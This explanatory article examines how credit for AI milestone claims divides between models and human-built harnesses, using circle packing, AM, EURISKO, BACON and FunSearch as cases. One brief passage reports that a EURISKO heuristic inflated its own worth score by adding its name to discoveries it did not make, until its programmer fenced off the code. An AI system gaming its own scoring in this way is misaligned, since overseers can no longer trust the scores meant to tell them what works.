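# Dividing credit between AI models and their human-built harnesses in milestone claims

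## What the model does and what people build around it

Announcements that an artificial intelligence has solved an open problem, won a medal or passed a named test usually describe the work of a model inside a harness. A model is a trained neural network, most often a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its weights (the numbers set by training) normally stay fixed while it works on a task. The harness is everything people build around the model to get a result: the prompts, the tools it can call, the memory carried between steps, the procedure for generating many attempts and the code that scores them. The model and harness together form a system, and strictly speaking, a reported score or discovery belongs to that system. A milestone claim is a public statement that an AI has, for the first time, reached a named level of performance or made a discovery. Dividing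 the credit for a milestone means working out how much of the result came from the model and how much from the people who designed the harness.

Definitions of "harness" vary. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where an agent is a system that acts over many steps. It also records a narrower use, in which "scaffold" means the model's instructions and tools and "harness" means only the loop that runs the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, formally defines a harness as a triple of procedures (C, U, T), where C selects the model's input, U carries out the model's actions and updates the state of the task, and T determines when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation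 harness, which runs and grades the tests. The broad sense in Hugging Face's formula works best for dividing credit because it includes every decision people made outside the network.

### From a problem to an announcement

Suppose a mathematician wants to fit 30 equal circles into a square of side 1, without overlaps, and make them as large as possible. She hopes a language model can help her beat the best published arrangement. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) uses this kind of packing problem to explain AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a short program to raise its score.

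Her **choice of problem** already matters. A computer can check a packing in a fraction of a second, and a slightly better packing gets a slightly better score, so a search can improve in small steps. Many open questions in mathematics have neither a quick check nor a score that rises gradually.

She then fixes the **search space**, the set of candidates that her formulation allows the system to consider. She could allow any list of 30 centre points, or only lists that are symmetrical about the diagonal. The symmetrical set is much smaller and quicker to search, but it excludes the best packing if that packing is asymmetrical. She could also ask for a program that outputs the centres, as people usually do with systems like AlphaEvolve. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, observe that people typically design the search space, the domain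 knowledge in the prompt and the method of evaluation, and that existing systems do not change any of these while they search. When the goal is a proof, the corresponding step is formalization, which means translating the problem from ordinary language into a language, such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe the resulting division of labour as AI exploring and Lean verifying. Lean checks only the statement it receives, so if the translation is careless, it can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

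The **evaluator** (or verifier) is the code that scores or checks a candidate answer. Bérczi's takes the centres $c_i = (x_i, y_i)$ and returns the largest radius they permit:

$$r = \min\Big(\min_i\{x_i,\ 1-x_i,\ y_i,\ 1-y_i\},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\Big)$$

The first term is the shortest distance from any centre to a wall, and the second is half the distance between the two closest centres. With two circles, centres at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) score 0.25, because the first term is smaller. Moving the centres inward to about (0.293, 0.293) and (0.707, 0.707) makes the two terms equal and raises the score to 0.293.

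It is easy to make mistakes in an evaluator. If the mathematician forgets to have it check the number of circles, a program that returns a single point in the middle of the square scores 0.5, more than any valid arrangement of 30. Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each of his three research problems, and between experiments he improved the test sets and scoring and closed loopholes like this one. He distinguishes editing the evaluator, which changes the meaning of the experiment, from editing the code that the model may rewrite, which changes the search strategy.

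The search also needs a **starting program**. One that places the circles in five rows of six would do, giving each a radius of one twelfth. A better starting program does not always lead to a better result. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to speed up computer systems, reports one task on which the search stagnated because it began from too simple a program. On another task, it reports that a simple starting program beat a stronger one that had restricted exploration.

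 The paper recommends three to five different starting programs.

The mathematician might also put **hints in the prompt**, such as the name of an optimization routine or a note that a purely hexagonal pattern can waste space along the walls. According to *Let the Barbarians In*, more hints speed up the search by narrowing the possibilities, but leave less room for broader exploration. Hints can also contain expertise that a reader of the final result never sees, as in the default circle-packing prompt that Gideoni and colleagues reprint from an existing system.

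The model first acts at this point. A **search loop** is the procedure that asks a model for many candidates, scores them and feeds some back. Here, it sends the model the current program and the prompt, and the model writes a changed version. The harness runs that version, the evaluator scores the output, and the loop picks which programs to show the model next. The model's contribution can be large. It may write an optimization method that nobody suggested, or spot a pattern worth hard-coding. But as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the model retains nothing between steps except what the harness gives back to it.

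Somebody also sets the **compute budget**, which decides how many attempts the system gets. If a single run has a one-in-twenty chance of beating the record, twenty independent runs have a 64% chance of doing so at least once, and a hundred runs have a 99% chance. The next step is **selecting the best run**, which Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares to several students working independently and submitting only the best solution. Selection doesn't affect whether a packing is valid, but it hides how reliable the system is, since the announcement looks the same after one run or a thousand.

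Finally, people **interpret the output**. The system returns 60 coordinates. Someone has to confirm that the radius beats the published record, work out whether the arrangement has a pattern that extends to other numbers of circles, and, to claim that no better packing exists, prove it. Bérczi leaves the step from experiment to theorem to the mathematician.

### Three claims under one headline

A headline such as "AI finds record packing of 30 circles" could be read in three ways. As a claim about the model, it means that the network can find such packings and would still find them in a plainer harness. As a claim about the system, it means that the network produced the packing in this harness and on this budget. As a claim about people and the system working together, it means that a mathematician who chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and repaired it between runs got a record with the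 system's help.

The packing alone supports only the joint claim. To support the system claim, the same harness should succeed again without human intervention. The model claim requires an ablation: removing or replacing one component and measuring how the result changes. The mathematician could delete the hints or put a weaker model into the same harness. If the weaker model finds the same packing, the stronger model deserves little of the credit for it.

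Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction between three ways people read a benchmark score: as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress, or as a property of the agent. They argue that only the last is well defined. Their list leaves out human collaborators, which is reasonable for benchmarks because people don't normally intervene during a run, though they often do in research.

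The harness can affect a system's benchmark score almost as much as the model does. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a software benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4, with the prompt, budget and evaluator held constant. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. These results come from tasks with many steps. Zhang and colleagues restrict their argument to such tasks and to models of similar strength, and there is no reason to expect the harness to matter this much on a short question, or where one model is far better than the rest.

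This matters most to someone who treats a milestone as evidence of how close AI is to solving new problems unaided. A new problem doesn't come with a search space or an evaluator. If people supplied both, the record packing shows that a model can propose good candidates once someone has defined exactly what "better" means. That leaves open whether the model could have turned a vague question into one that a computer can score, which may be the harder part of many problems.

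In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks: some tools, at some expense, with some human supervision, accomplish some tasks with some success rate and at some level of quality. A headline typically gives the task but leaves out the expense, supervision and success rate. Tao complains that people often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding or the compute, and that they announce successes but not failures. In a post after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, he wrote that a tool's capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and assistance it gets and on how people report its results.

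Human mathematicians also inherit their formulations from others, use software and throw away failed attempts, and nobody values their theorems less for it. This is a good reason not to value the packing less, but it doesn't help predict what the system would do next time without a mathematician involved.

Models can also write parts of the harness. Bérczi reports that AlphaEvolve's interface uses Gemini models to suggest and write evaluators, and that he generated others with AI coding tools outside that interface. He still decided what the scores should reward. So the inputs named above are places to look for human work, but in any given case a model may have done some of it.

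### Work done once and work repeated for each task

A reusable harness is one that people fix in advance and use unchanged on many different tasks. A bespoke harness is one they design or tune for a single benchmark or problem. The difference matters for forecasts because a general search loop, once built, can be used on the next problem without further work, so for practical purposes it is part of what the AI can do. Work that experts must repeat for every problem limits how many problems the system can tackle, however good the model is. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* notes that loading prompts with task-specific instructions does not scale across many tasks.

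Some work is only partly reusable. People can reuse the circle evaluator for 31 circles without new thought, but they have to change it slightly for circles in a triangle and replace it for a problem about prime numbers. A harness can also look reusable even though its makers spent a long time tuning its settings on the benchmark where they report its score.

The division can also change over time through absorption, when a later model does by itself what a human-built component did for an earlier one. The table shows how often people supply each input and what a model would have to do to absorb it.

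| Human input | How often people usually supply it | What absorption would require of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Every task | Finding an open question worth attempting |
| Search space | Every task | Deciding what kind of object to look for |
| Evaluator | Every task or family of tasks | Writing a check without loopholes |
| Starting program | Every task | Writing a usable first attempt |
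| Hints in the prompt | Every task, if at all | Recalling or looking up the relevant methods |
| Search loop | Once | Deciding what to keep, retry and abandon |
| Compute budget | Every task, often under a general limit | Judging when more search is not worth the cost |
| Selection of the best run | Once if a rule decides, every task if a person does | Telling its good answers from its bad ones |
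| Interpretation | Every task | Recognizing what is new and explaining why it holds |

Anthropic described a small example in a March 2026 post on harnesses for building software. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model tended to wrap up work early as its context window (the text a model can take in at once) filled, so engineers had the harness clear the window and restart the model from written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, and the engineer who wrote the post dropped the resets. After Opus 4.6 was released, he also removed the step that split the work into short sprints, but he kept a planning component because the model attempted too little without it. He had first tried cutting many parts at once and could not tell which ones mattered, so he switched to removing them one at a time. This informal ablation rested on one engineer's judgement of the results, but it suggests that a model's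 heavy reliance on a harness today is weak evidence that models will rely on it as heavily a year from now.

### Work put into training

People also shape a result before the model is given the problem. They choose the training data and design the rewards that reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) uses to adjust the weights. According to Hugging Face's glossary, a mistake in a prompt can be fixed by editing it, while a mistake in what the model sees during training can mean training it again. For dividing credit, it matters that help given in training goes with the model into every later task, while help in a harness stays in that harness. A model that had practised on thousands of packing problems might need no hints about hexagonal patterns, and would look unaided to anyone who inspected only the prompt.

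The model's contribution can be hard to separate from the harness's. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites Polar, a method that runs reinforcement learning through existing harnesses without modifying them. Gains for the same model ranged from 0.6 points under its own developer's harness, Qwen Code, to 22.6 points under OpenAI's Codex. One plausible explanation is that the model already suited Qwen Code but had to learn to work inside Codex. If so, training partly taught the model to use a particular harness.

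Test-time reinforcement learning goes further by training the model on variants of a target problem during the attempt to solve it. The mathematician's system might train on packing 28, 29, 31 and 32 circles, updating its weights, and then return to 30. Like a hint in the prompt, this effort is specific to one task, but it changes the weights. The network that finds the packing therefore differs from the one its developer released, and anyone who credits "the model" has to say which one they mean.

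## AM, EURISKO and BACON: credit disputes over early discovery programs

Disputes over credit are older than trained models. In the 1970s and early 1980s, a few AI researchers wrote programs meant to make discoveries in mathematics and science. These programs had no trained weights and started from handwritten rules, so people argued over how much of each discovery the programmer had put in beforehand.

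The best known of these programs was AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. It was designed to propose new mathematical concepts and conjectures about them (Lenat 1976), but it did not attempt proofs.

### How AM reached the primes

AM stored each concept as a frame, a data structure with about 25 named slots for things like the concept's definition, examples, generalizations and worth. Lenat supplied 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, but did not include numbers. He left most of the slots blank. AM spent its whole run filling in slots, which sometimes created new concepts with blank slots of their own.

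AM kept an agenda of tasks, each with reasons in its favour and a priority based on those reasons, and repeatedly carried out the task at the top. Of its roughly 250 heuristics (rules of thumb), some added tasks to the agenda, some created concepts, and some scored how interesting a concept was.

One of AM's heuristics was that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a looser version of the test may be more interesting. Few of the pairs of sets AM tried were equal, so it loosened "equal" to "has the same length as", a forerunner of the natural numbers. From there it reached multiplication, then its inverse, and then the operation that lists a number's divisors.

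Lenat explains the next step with another heuristic: if a function's outputs can be ordered, look at the inputs that give extreme outputs. For example, 12 has six divisors, while 7 has only two. In Lenat's published run, AM created separate concepts for numbers with no divisors, one, two and three. It found no numbers without divisors and only the number 1 with one divisor, so it lowered the worth of those two concepts. It found plenty of numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes, and raised the worth of that concept.

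Later in the same run, AM found that every even number it tried could be written as a sum of primes. This is the pattern behind Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes.

Lenat's task-by-task trace of AM's best run shows the user helping, although he writes that AM received no help. AM's methods for finding square roots, factorizations and divisors were slow, and each time the user supplied a better algorithm. This probably affected AM's speed more than its direction, because AM had already found examples with the slow methods. The user also named the conjectures. AM recorded the Goldbach pattern as a certain set never being empty, and it takes someone who knows number theory to distinguish that from any other regularity.

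In a draft chapter, *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat counted about 200 new concepts. He considered about 130 of them defensible and about two dozen significant, and called the remaining sixty or seventy "real losers". He also saw a problem with crediting AM for rediscoveries, because a programmer who already knows an idea may unconsciously write heuristics that lead to it. Lenat therefore counted an idea as new only if neither he nor the user had known it.

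The two ideas that passed were a geometric use of Goldbach's conjecture and numbers, such as 12, that have more divisors than any smaller number. AM found a regularity in how these numbers factorize, and Lenat developed it into a small theory. He then learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers and found the same regularity in 1915. This is much better evidence for AM than the primes are, though a person still did the later work. *Evaluating AM* acknowledges more generally that AM's best examples were fully developed only by people.

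### What the published description left out

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna's 1984 case study of AM disputed how Lenat had reported the program. They compared the published description with what the program must actually have done, and found the techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They used AM to illustrate a wider complaint that AI researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating their theoretical content, which gave others little to build on.

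This matters for credit because AM's appeal was that it seemed to need so little. A heuristic stated in one English sentence sounds like general good sense. If the code behind it is long and full of special cases, more of the discovery may have come from the programmer. Lenat conceded that his write-up was sloppy in places. He had listed 243 separate rules, but the program often combined several into one large piece of code, leaving about 150. He maintained that the agenda worked as described, and that the obscure parts contained knowledge about programming in Lisp, the language he used, and nothing specific to mathematics.

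Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. This is slightly unfair to Lenat, who ran several ablations for his thesis. When he made AM pick tasks at random from the agenda, it performed very differently, so the priorities mattered. When he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there as in its original domain, which suggests that the heuristics did not simply encode a path to number theory. But his experiments varied only the concepts, the heuristics and the scoring, and not the programming language, which turned out to be very important.

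### Why Lisp made mathematics easy

Lenat and Brown replied to Ritchie and Hanna in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which traces much of AM's success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematical concepts. Lenat had already set out the argument in detail in *EURISKO* (1983).

AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for "set of sets", for instance, checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. AM made edits like this and then looked for examples of whatever the new program defined. It was therefore exploring short Lisp programs, although it appeared to be exploring mathematics.

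This worked because many useful mathematical ideas are short expressions in Lisp, so a small edit to one often produces another. Lenat credits this to John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and to the logician Alonzo Church, whose work McCarthy drew on. He writes that this makes it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

Lenat's evidence is a set of before-and-after comparisons. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits came to produce little of value. When Lenat tried to discover new heuristics by the same method, the results were terrible because many heuristics contained pieces of code more than a page long. He then spent years splitting the heuristics into many small slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce good results again.

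This is close to an ablation of the representation, since the operations stayed much the same while the form of the material changed. The comparison is informal, because Lenat gives no success rates and other parts of the program changed over those years. But it is consistent with recent tests of code-evolving systems, in which the formulation of a problem mattered more than the search.

Lenat also found a piece of arithmetic hidden in AM's starting concepts. He had given the program bags, collections that can contain the same item more than once. A bag is the natural way to represent numbers to be multiplied, since 2 × 2 × 3 uses 2 twice. He concluded that AM's later discovery of arithmetic had little significance.

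I think AM still deserves some credit despite this. A good representation makes valuable concepts common, but something still has to pick them out, and the random-agenda experiment shows that AM's priorities affected the outcome. The role of the representation does mean that AM's record in elementary mathematics was a poor guide to how the method would do elsewhere. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

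### EURISKO and the 60/40 split

EURISKO, Lenat's successor to AM, created new heuristics as well as new concepts. Its best-known success came in a tournament of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules were more than a hundred pages long, and the design of the fleets decided most battles.

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into general design rules, which guided later alterations. After many rounds it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet also included a tiny ship that enemies could hardly hit, an idea from a simulated battle in which a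 lifeboat was one side's only survivor.

The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Many of its designs exploited quirks in the rules. For example, one hit to a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that 100 would remain after the first hit.

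Roughly every twelve hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he liked. He therefore put the credit for the win at "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognized the significance of most of them. He said he recognized the significance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted much time. The journalist George Johnson later wrote that EURISKO had followed principles it discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor", which makes Lenat's share sound much smaller than 60%.

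Lenat was unusually candid in giving a 60/40 split, but it was his judgement, not a measurement. He reports no run of the fleet design without his culling. If he was right that both he and EURISKO were necessary, such a run could not have produced that split either, because removing either one would have lost the tournament, and each would have appeared responsible for the whole win.

Other comparisons are better evidence of what EURISKO added. The game's designers had built a mathematical model that favoured about twenty huge ships, and most entrants brought fleets of that kind. EURISKO started near that design and moved far from it. But the runner-up in 1981 had a fleet similar to EURISKO's, though less extreme, and Lenat mentions no program behind it. In a separate simulation of biological evolution, Lenat found almost no progress when changes were random and rapid progress when heuristics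 guided them. This supports the value of the heuristics but doesn't justify assigning them any particular percentage of the credit.

EURISKO had its own credit problem. One heuristic reached a worth of nearly 999, close to the maximum, by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Lenat eventually put some code out of the program's reach to prevent this kind of behavior. The scores meant to identify useful heuristics therefore depended on a person noticing when they were wrong.

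### BACON and the two columns of numbers

BACON most clearly illustrates the objection that a representation may already contain the discovery. Pat Langley began the program in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon and others. It searched tables of numbers for laws. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. When a quantity stayed constant, BACON reported a law.

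Its most famous example was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the sun, $D$, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, $P$. The table below shows the steps using modern values, with $D$ in multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun and $P$ in Earth years.

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
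| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance and period rise together, so BACON computes $D/P$. That ratio falls as distance rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. This new quantity rises as $D/P$ falls, so BACON multiplies those and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law.

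David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that people had done the hard part before the program started. BACON was given exactly the two quantities that the law relates. Kepler had to find them among a mass of information, much of it irrelevant or misleading, at a time when many astronomers still doubted that the planets went round the sun. The three critics argued more broadly that forming representations is a central part of thinking, and that AI researchers were leaving it out by supplying representations ready-made.

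The objection covers two kinds of help. Picking two columns from a larger table is easy to automate, because a table with ten columns has only 45 pairs and a program could try them all. Getting a column of distances from the sun is much harder, because it takes observations and a theory that puts the sun at the centre. BACON did not show that a program could produce such a column.

In 1990, Simon and Yulin Qin gave fourteen people the planetary figures without saying what the numbers represented, and four found Kepler's law. This supports Simon's view that finding a law in data can be ordinary problem-solving, which a program can model. It also supports the critics, because if some people can find the law in a laboratory session, that step cannot be most of what made Kepler's achievement difficult.

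Langley later answered differently in *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (1998). He identified five steps at which developers or users can influence a discovery system, including how they formulate the problem and represent the data. He recommended this intervention as the best way to use such programs, and described the human role in each of seven new scientific discoveries made with their help. This was a good defence of discovery software as a tool for scientists, but in making it Langley gave up the stronger claim that the program made the discovery by itself, and accepted that any account of the result should include what people did.

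## FunSearch and the cap set result

The division of labour is easier to see in FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, than in AM or BACON, because people wrote most of each program and a language model rewrote a single function inside it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reported better rules for packing items into bins and new results on the cap set problem, an open question in combinatorics.

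### Cap sets

The cap set problem is to find, for each $n$, the largest set of points in an $n$-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Such a set is called a cap set. Each point is a list of $n$ numbers, all of them 0, 1 or 2, so the grid has $3^n$ points. Three different points lie on a line if, in every position, their entries are either all the same or all different.

In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would complete a line with (0,0) and (1,1), and each of the other four points would also complete a line. Four is the maximum in two dimensions. The points made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set in any dimension, because two values can never be "all different" across three points. This gives $2^n$ points, which is usually below the maximum. In three dimensions it gives 8, and the maximum is 9. Mathematicians know the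 exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112.

### One function inside a human-written program

For each problem, people gave FunSearch an evaluator and a program skeleton that stayed fixed during the search. The cap set evaluator returned the size of the set. The skeleton started with an empty set, went through the points in order of priority, and added each one that didn't complete a line, so it always produced a valid cap set, however bad the priorities were. The model wrote only the priority function, which takes a point and returns a number.

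A three-dimensional example shows what the model and the skeleton each contribute. If the starting function gives every point the same priority, and ties go to the point that comes first in numerical order, the skeleton picks the 8 points made of 0s and 1s and then stops. Now suppose the model writes a function that returns 1 if the third entry equals the remainder when $x^2+y^2$ is divided by 3, where $x$ and $y$ are the first two entries, and 0 otherwise. Nine points get a 1, and no three of them lie on a line, so the skeleton takes all nine and reaches the maximum. The model's line of code contains the mathematical idea, but it is only useful because the skeleton turns priorities into a cap set. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a priority function is good or bad only relative to a particular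 skeleton.

The search loop keeps programs in separate groups called islands, each of which begins with a copy of the starting function. To write a prompt, it picks an island at random and draws two programs from it. Programs with identical scores on every input form a cluster, and the probability of drawing from cluster $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_i$ is the cluster's score and $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. If $T$ were 10, a cluster scoring 450 would be about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 440. Within a cluster, the loop favours shorter programs.

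The prompt shows the two functions, lower score first, as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. It ends with the header of an empty `priority_v2`, which the model completes. The harness runs the new function, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it on the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island, so that the search doesn't spend all its time on variations of one mediocre idea.

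The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code, and its weights stayed fixed. The prompt can include comments describing the task, so Davis (2024) slightly overstates the case in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* when he writes that nobody told the model what problem it was working on or what the overall program was. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues believed the model made little use of such context. They described it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

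### 512 points in eight dimensions

The largest previously known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The FunSearch paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs in eight dimensions reached 512. At that rate, an even chance of reaching it at least once would take about 24 runs. The philosophical paper *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) stresses that a suitable priority function emerged only from a long sequence of suggestions and selections, rather than immediately from the model.

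Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows with the dimension than about its value in any one dimension. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions, its growth rate, called the capacity, is

$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$$

A cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions shows that $C$ is at least $512^{1/8}$, or about 2.181, which is weaker than the lower bound of 2.2180 that mathematicians had already proved. FunSearch improved on that earlier bound with a different method, in which people played a much larger part.

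### Reading a symmetry out of the code

The different route was to search for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set is also made of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s. Every list has the same number $w$ of non-zero entries, and no two lists have them in the same set of positions. Any three lists must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one non-zero number. The set is full if it has a list for every possible choice of positions, which means 792 lists when each has length 12 and seven non-zero entries.

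FunSearch found a full set of this size in three of five runs, which raised the lower bound on $C$ to 2.2184. When the researchers read one of the programs, they noticed that it handled the twelve positions in four groups of three (0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and so on). *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes their account of then checking whether the set itself had the same symmetry. It did, since rotating the entries within any of the groups left the set unchanged.

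The researchers then told FunSearch to look only for symmetric sets. Four groups that rotate independently have $3^4 = 81$ combined rotations, so a single decision can settle up to 81 lists. The smaller search space made longer lists manageable. FunSearch found a full set of 3,003 lists of length 15 and a partial set of 237,984 lists of length 24. The partial set raised the bound to 2.2202.

| Step | Who or what did it |
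|---|---|
| Choosing to work through admissible sets | People, following earlier mathematicians |
| Writing the skeleton and the evaluator | People |
| Writing candidate priority functions | The model |
| Scoring and selecting them | The evaluator and search loop |
| Noticing the four groups in the code | People |
| Checking that the set was symmetric | People |
| Restricting the search to symmetric sets | People |
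| Finding larger sets within the restriction | The model and search loop |

About four fifths of the improvement, the step from 2.2184 to 2.2202, came after people restricted the search. Davis credits Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team, with noticing the symmetry, and gives him "99.99% of the credit" for this exchange with the program. That seems too high. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, fewer than 1% of full sets of length 12 have the symmetry, but all three successful runs found symmetric ones. The team attributes this to the search's preference for short programs and the model's tendency to write code the way people do. Ellenberg and his colleagues recognized the symmetry and saw how to use it, but the system had given them an unusually informative example.

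Restricting the search by hand was also normal practice in this field. The mathematician behind the earlier record had used a general-purpose solver with constraints based partly on "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". FunSearch changed the source of the restriction, which the researchers could now find by reading a program.

### Which parts made the difference

In the supplement, the team also reports ablations on the 3,003-list problem, with five runs of each version. The complete system found the full set in two runs. A version that put only one earlier program in each prompt found it once. The versions without islands, without feeding programs back into the prompt, or without the usual skeleton never found it. Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one, or even to distinguish two from none very reliably. The average scores are more informative, and they fell furthest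 when the team removed the skeleton or the feedback.

These tests understate the human contribution. In the version "without" a skeleton, the model had to output an ordered list of candidates, but human-written code still built the set greedily from that list. All the versions also searched only symmetric sets. In a separate comparison in the supplement, FunSearch failed to find the full set of 3,003 without this restriction.

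To measure the model's contribution, the team replaced Codey with StarCoder, a smaller open model. StarCoder never found the full set in five runs, but it still beat the earlier bound on the capacity. The team also tried replacing the model with random edits to the code. After more than 50 million programs, the best result from random edits was still 240 lists short of the full set. The researchers had tuned these edits with FunSearch's best programs in mind, and still kept having to add operations by hand. The model therefore contributed something the harness could not provide on its own, and saved people a lot of work specific to the problem. The results also suggest that many models trained on code could have made this contribution. The random edits did better than the team expected, which they took as evidence that the skeleton and the evolutionary search are powerful.

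Ellenberg and colleagues later rebuilt FunSearch for ordinary mathematicians and tried seven models on the eight-dimensional cap set problem, with eight runs each. The best result was 448, well below the pre-FunSearch record. Two of the cheapest models reached it at less than a dollar a run, while GPT-4o cost $20 a run and reached only 397. The failure to reach 512 is little evidence about the original result, because even at the original success rate, all 56 runs would miss 512 about a fifth of the time, and these runs were probably far shorter, with budgets of about two million tokens (fragments of text). Ellenberg and colleagues warn that newer models may have been trained on the record-breaking program, though none of the models they tried reproduced the record.

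They also found that several short runs worked better than one long one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, eight short runs costing $4 in total reached 379, while single runs costing $25 reached 370 and 349.

The formulation mattered in their experiments too. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a square grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. When they changed the skeleton so that the priority function chose points to remove instead of points to add, random priorities did better on average than the ones FunSearch had learned. Imposing a symmetry on a 64-by-64 grid raised the best result from 86 points to 96, although the original version could also reach 96 with more computing. Gideoni and colleagues likewise found that the formulation determines the best result such a search can achieve.

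### Bin packing and the two-threshold rule

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scored the available bins.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured the percentage of bins used above a theoretical minimum. On a standard benchmark, FunSearch's rule reduced this excess from best fit's 5.81% to 5.30% on the smallest problems and from 4.94% to 2.47% on the largest. With 100,000 items drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in scheduling problems, the excess fell from 3.79% to 0.03%. All ten runs on the Weibull problem beat best fit, so this result was reliable, unlike the 512-point cap set.

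Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the rules succeeded. In the standard benchmark, bins hold 150 and items range from 20 to 100. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 65 left and another has 100. Best fit uses the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which no later item can fill. FunSearch's rule uses the second and leaves 50, which a later item might fill. The rule's code has eleven branches, but most never affect the choice. In practice, it takes a bin if the gap would be 7 or less, and otherwise looks for one where the gap would be more than 21.

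Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a simple rule with two thresholds, which accepts a very tight fit and otherwise requires a gap large enough to be useful. With thresholds tuned for each distribution, the rule used on average 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the uniform benchmark and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull one. All their runs, including the tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop.

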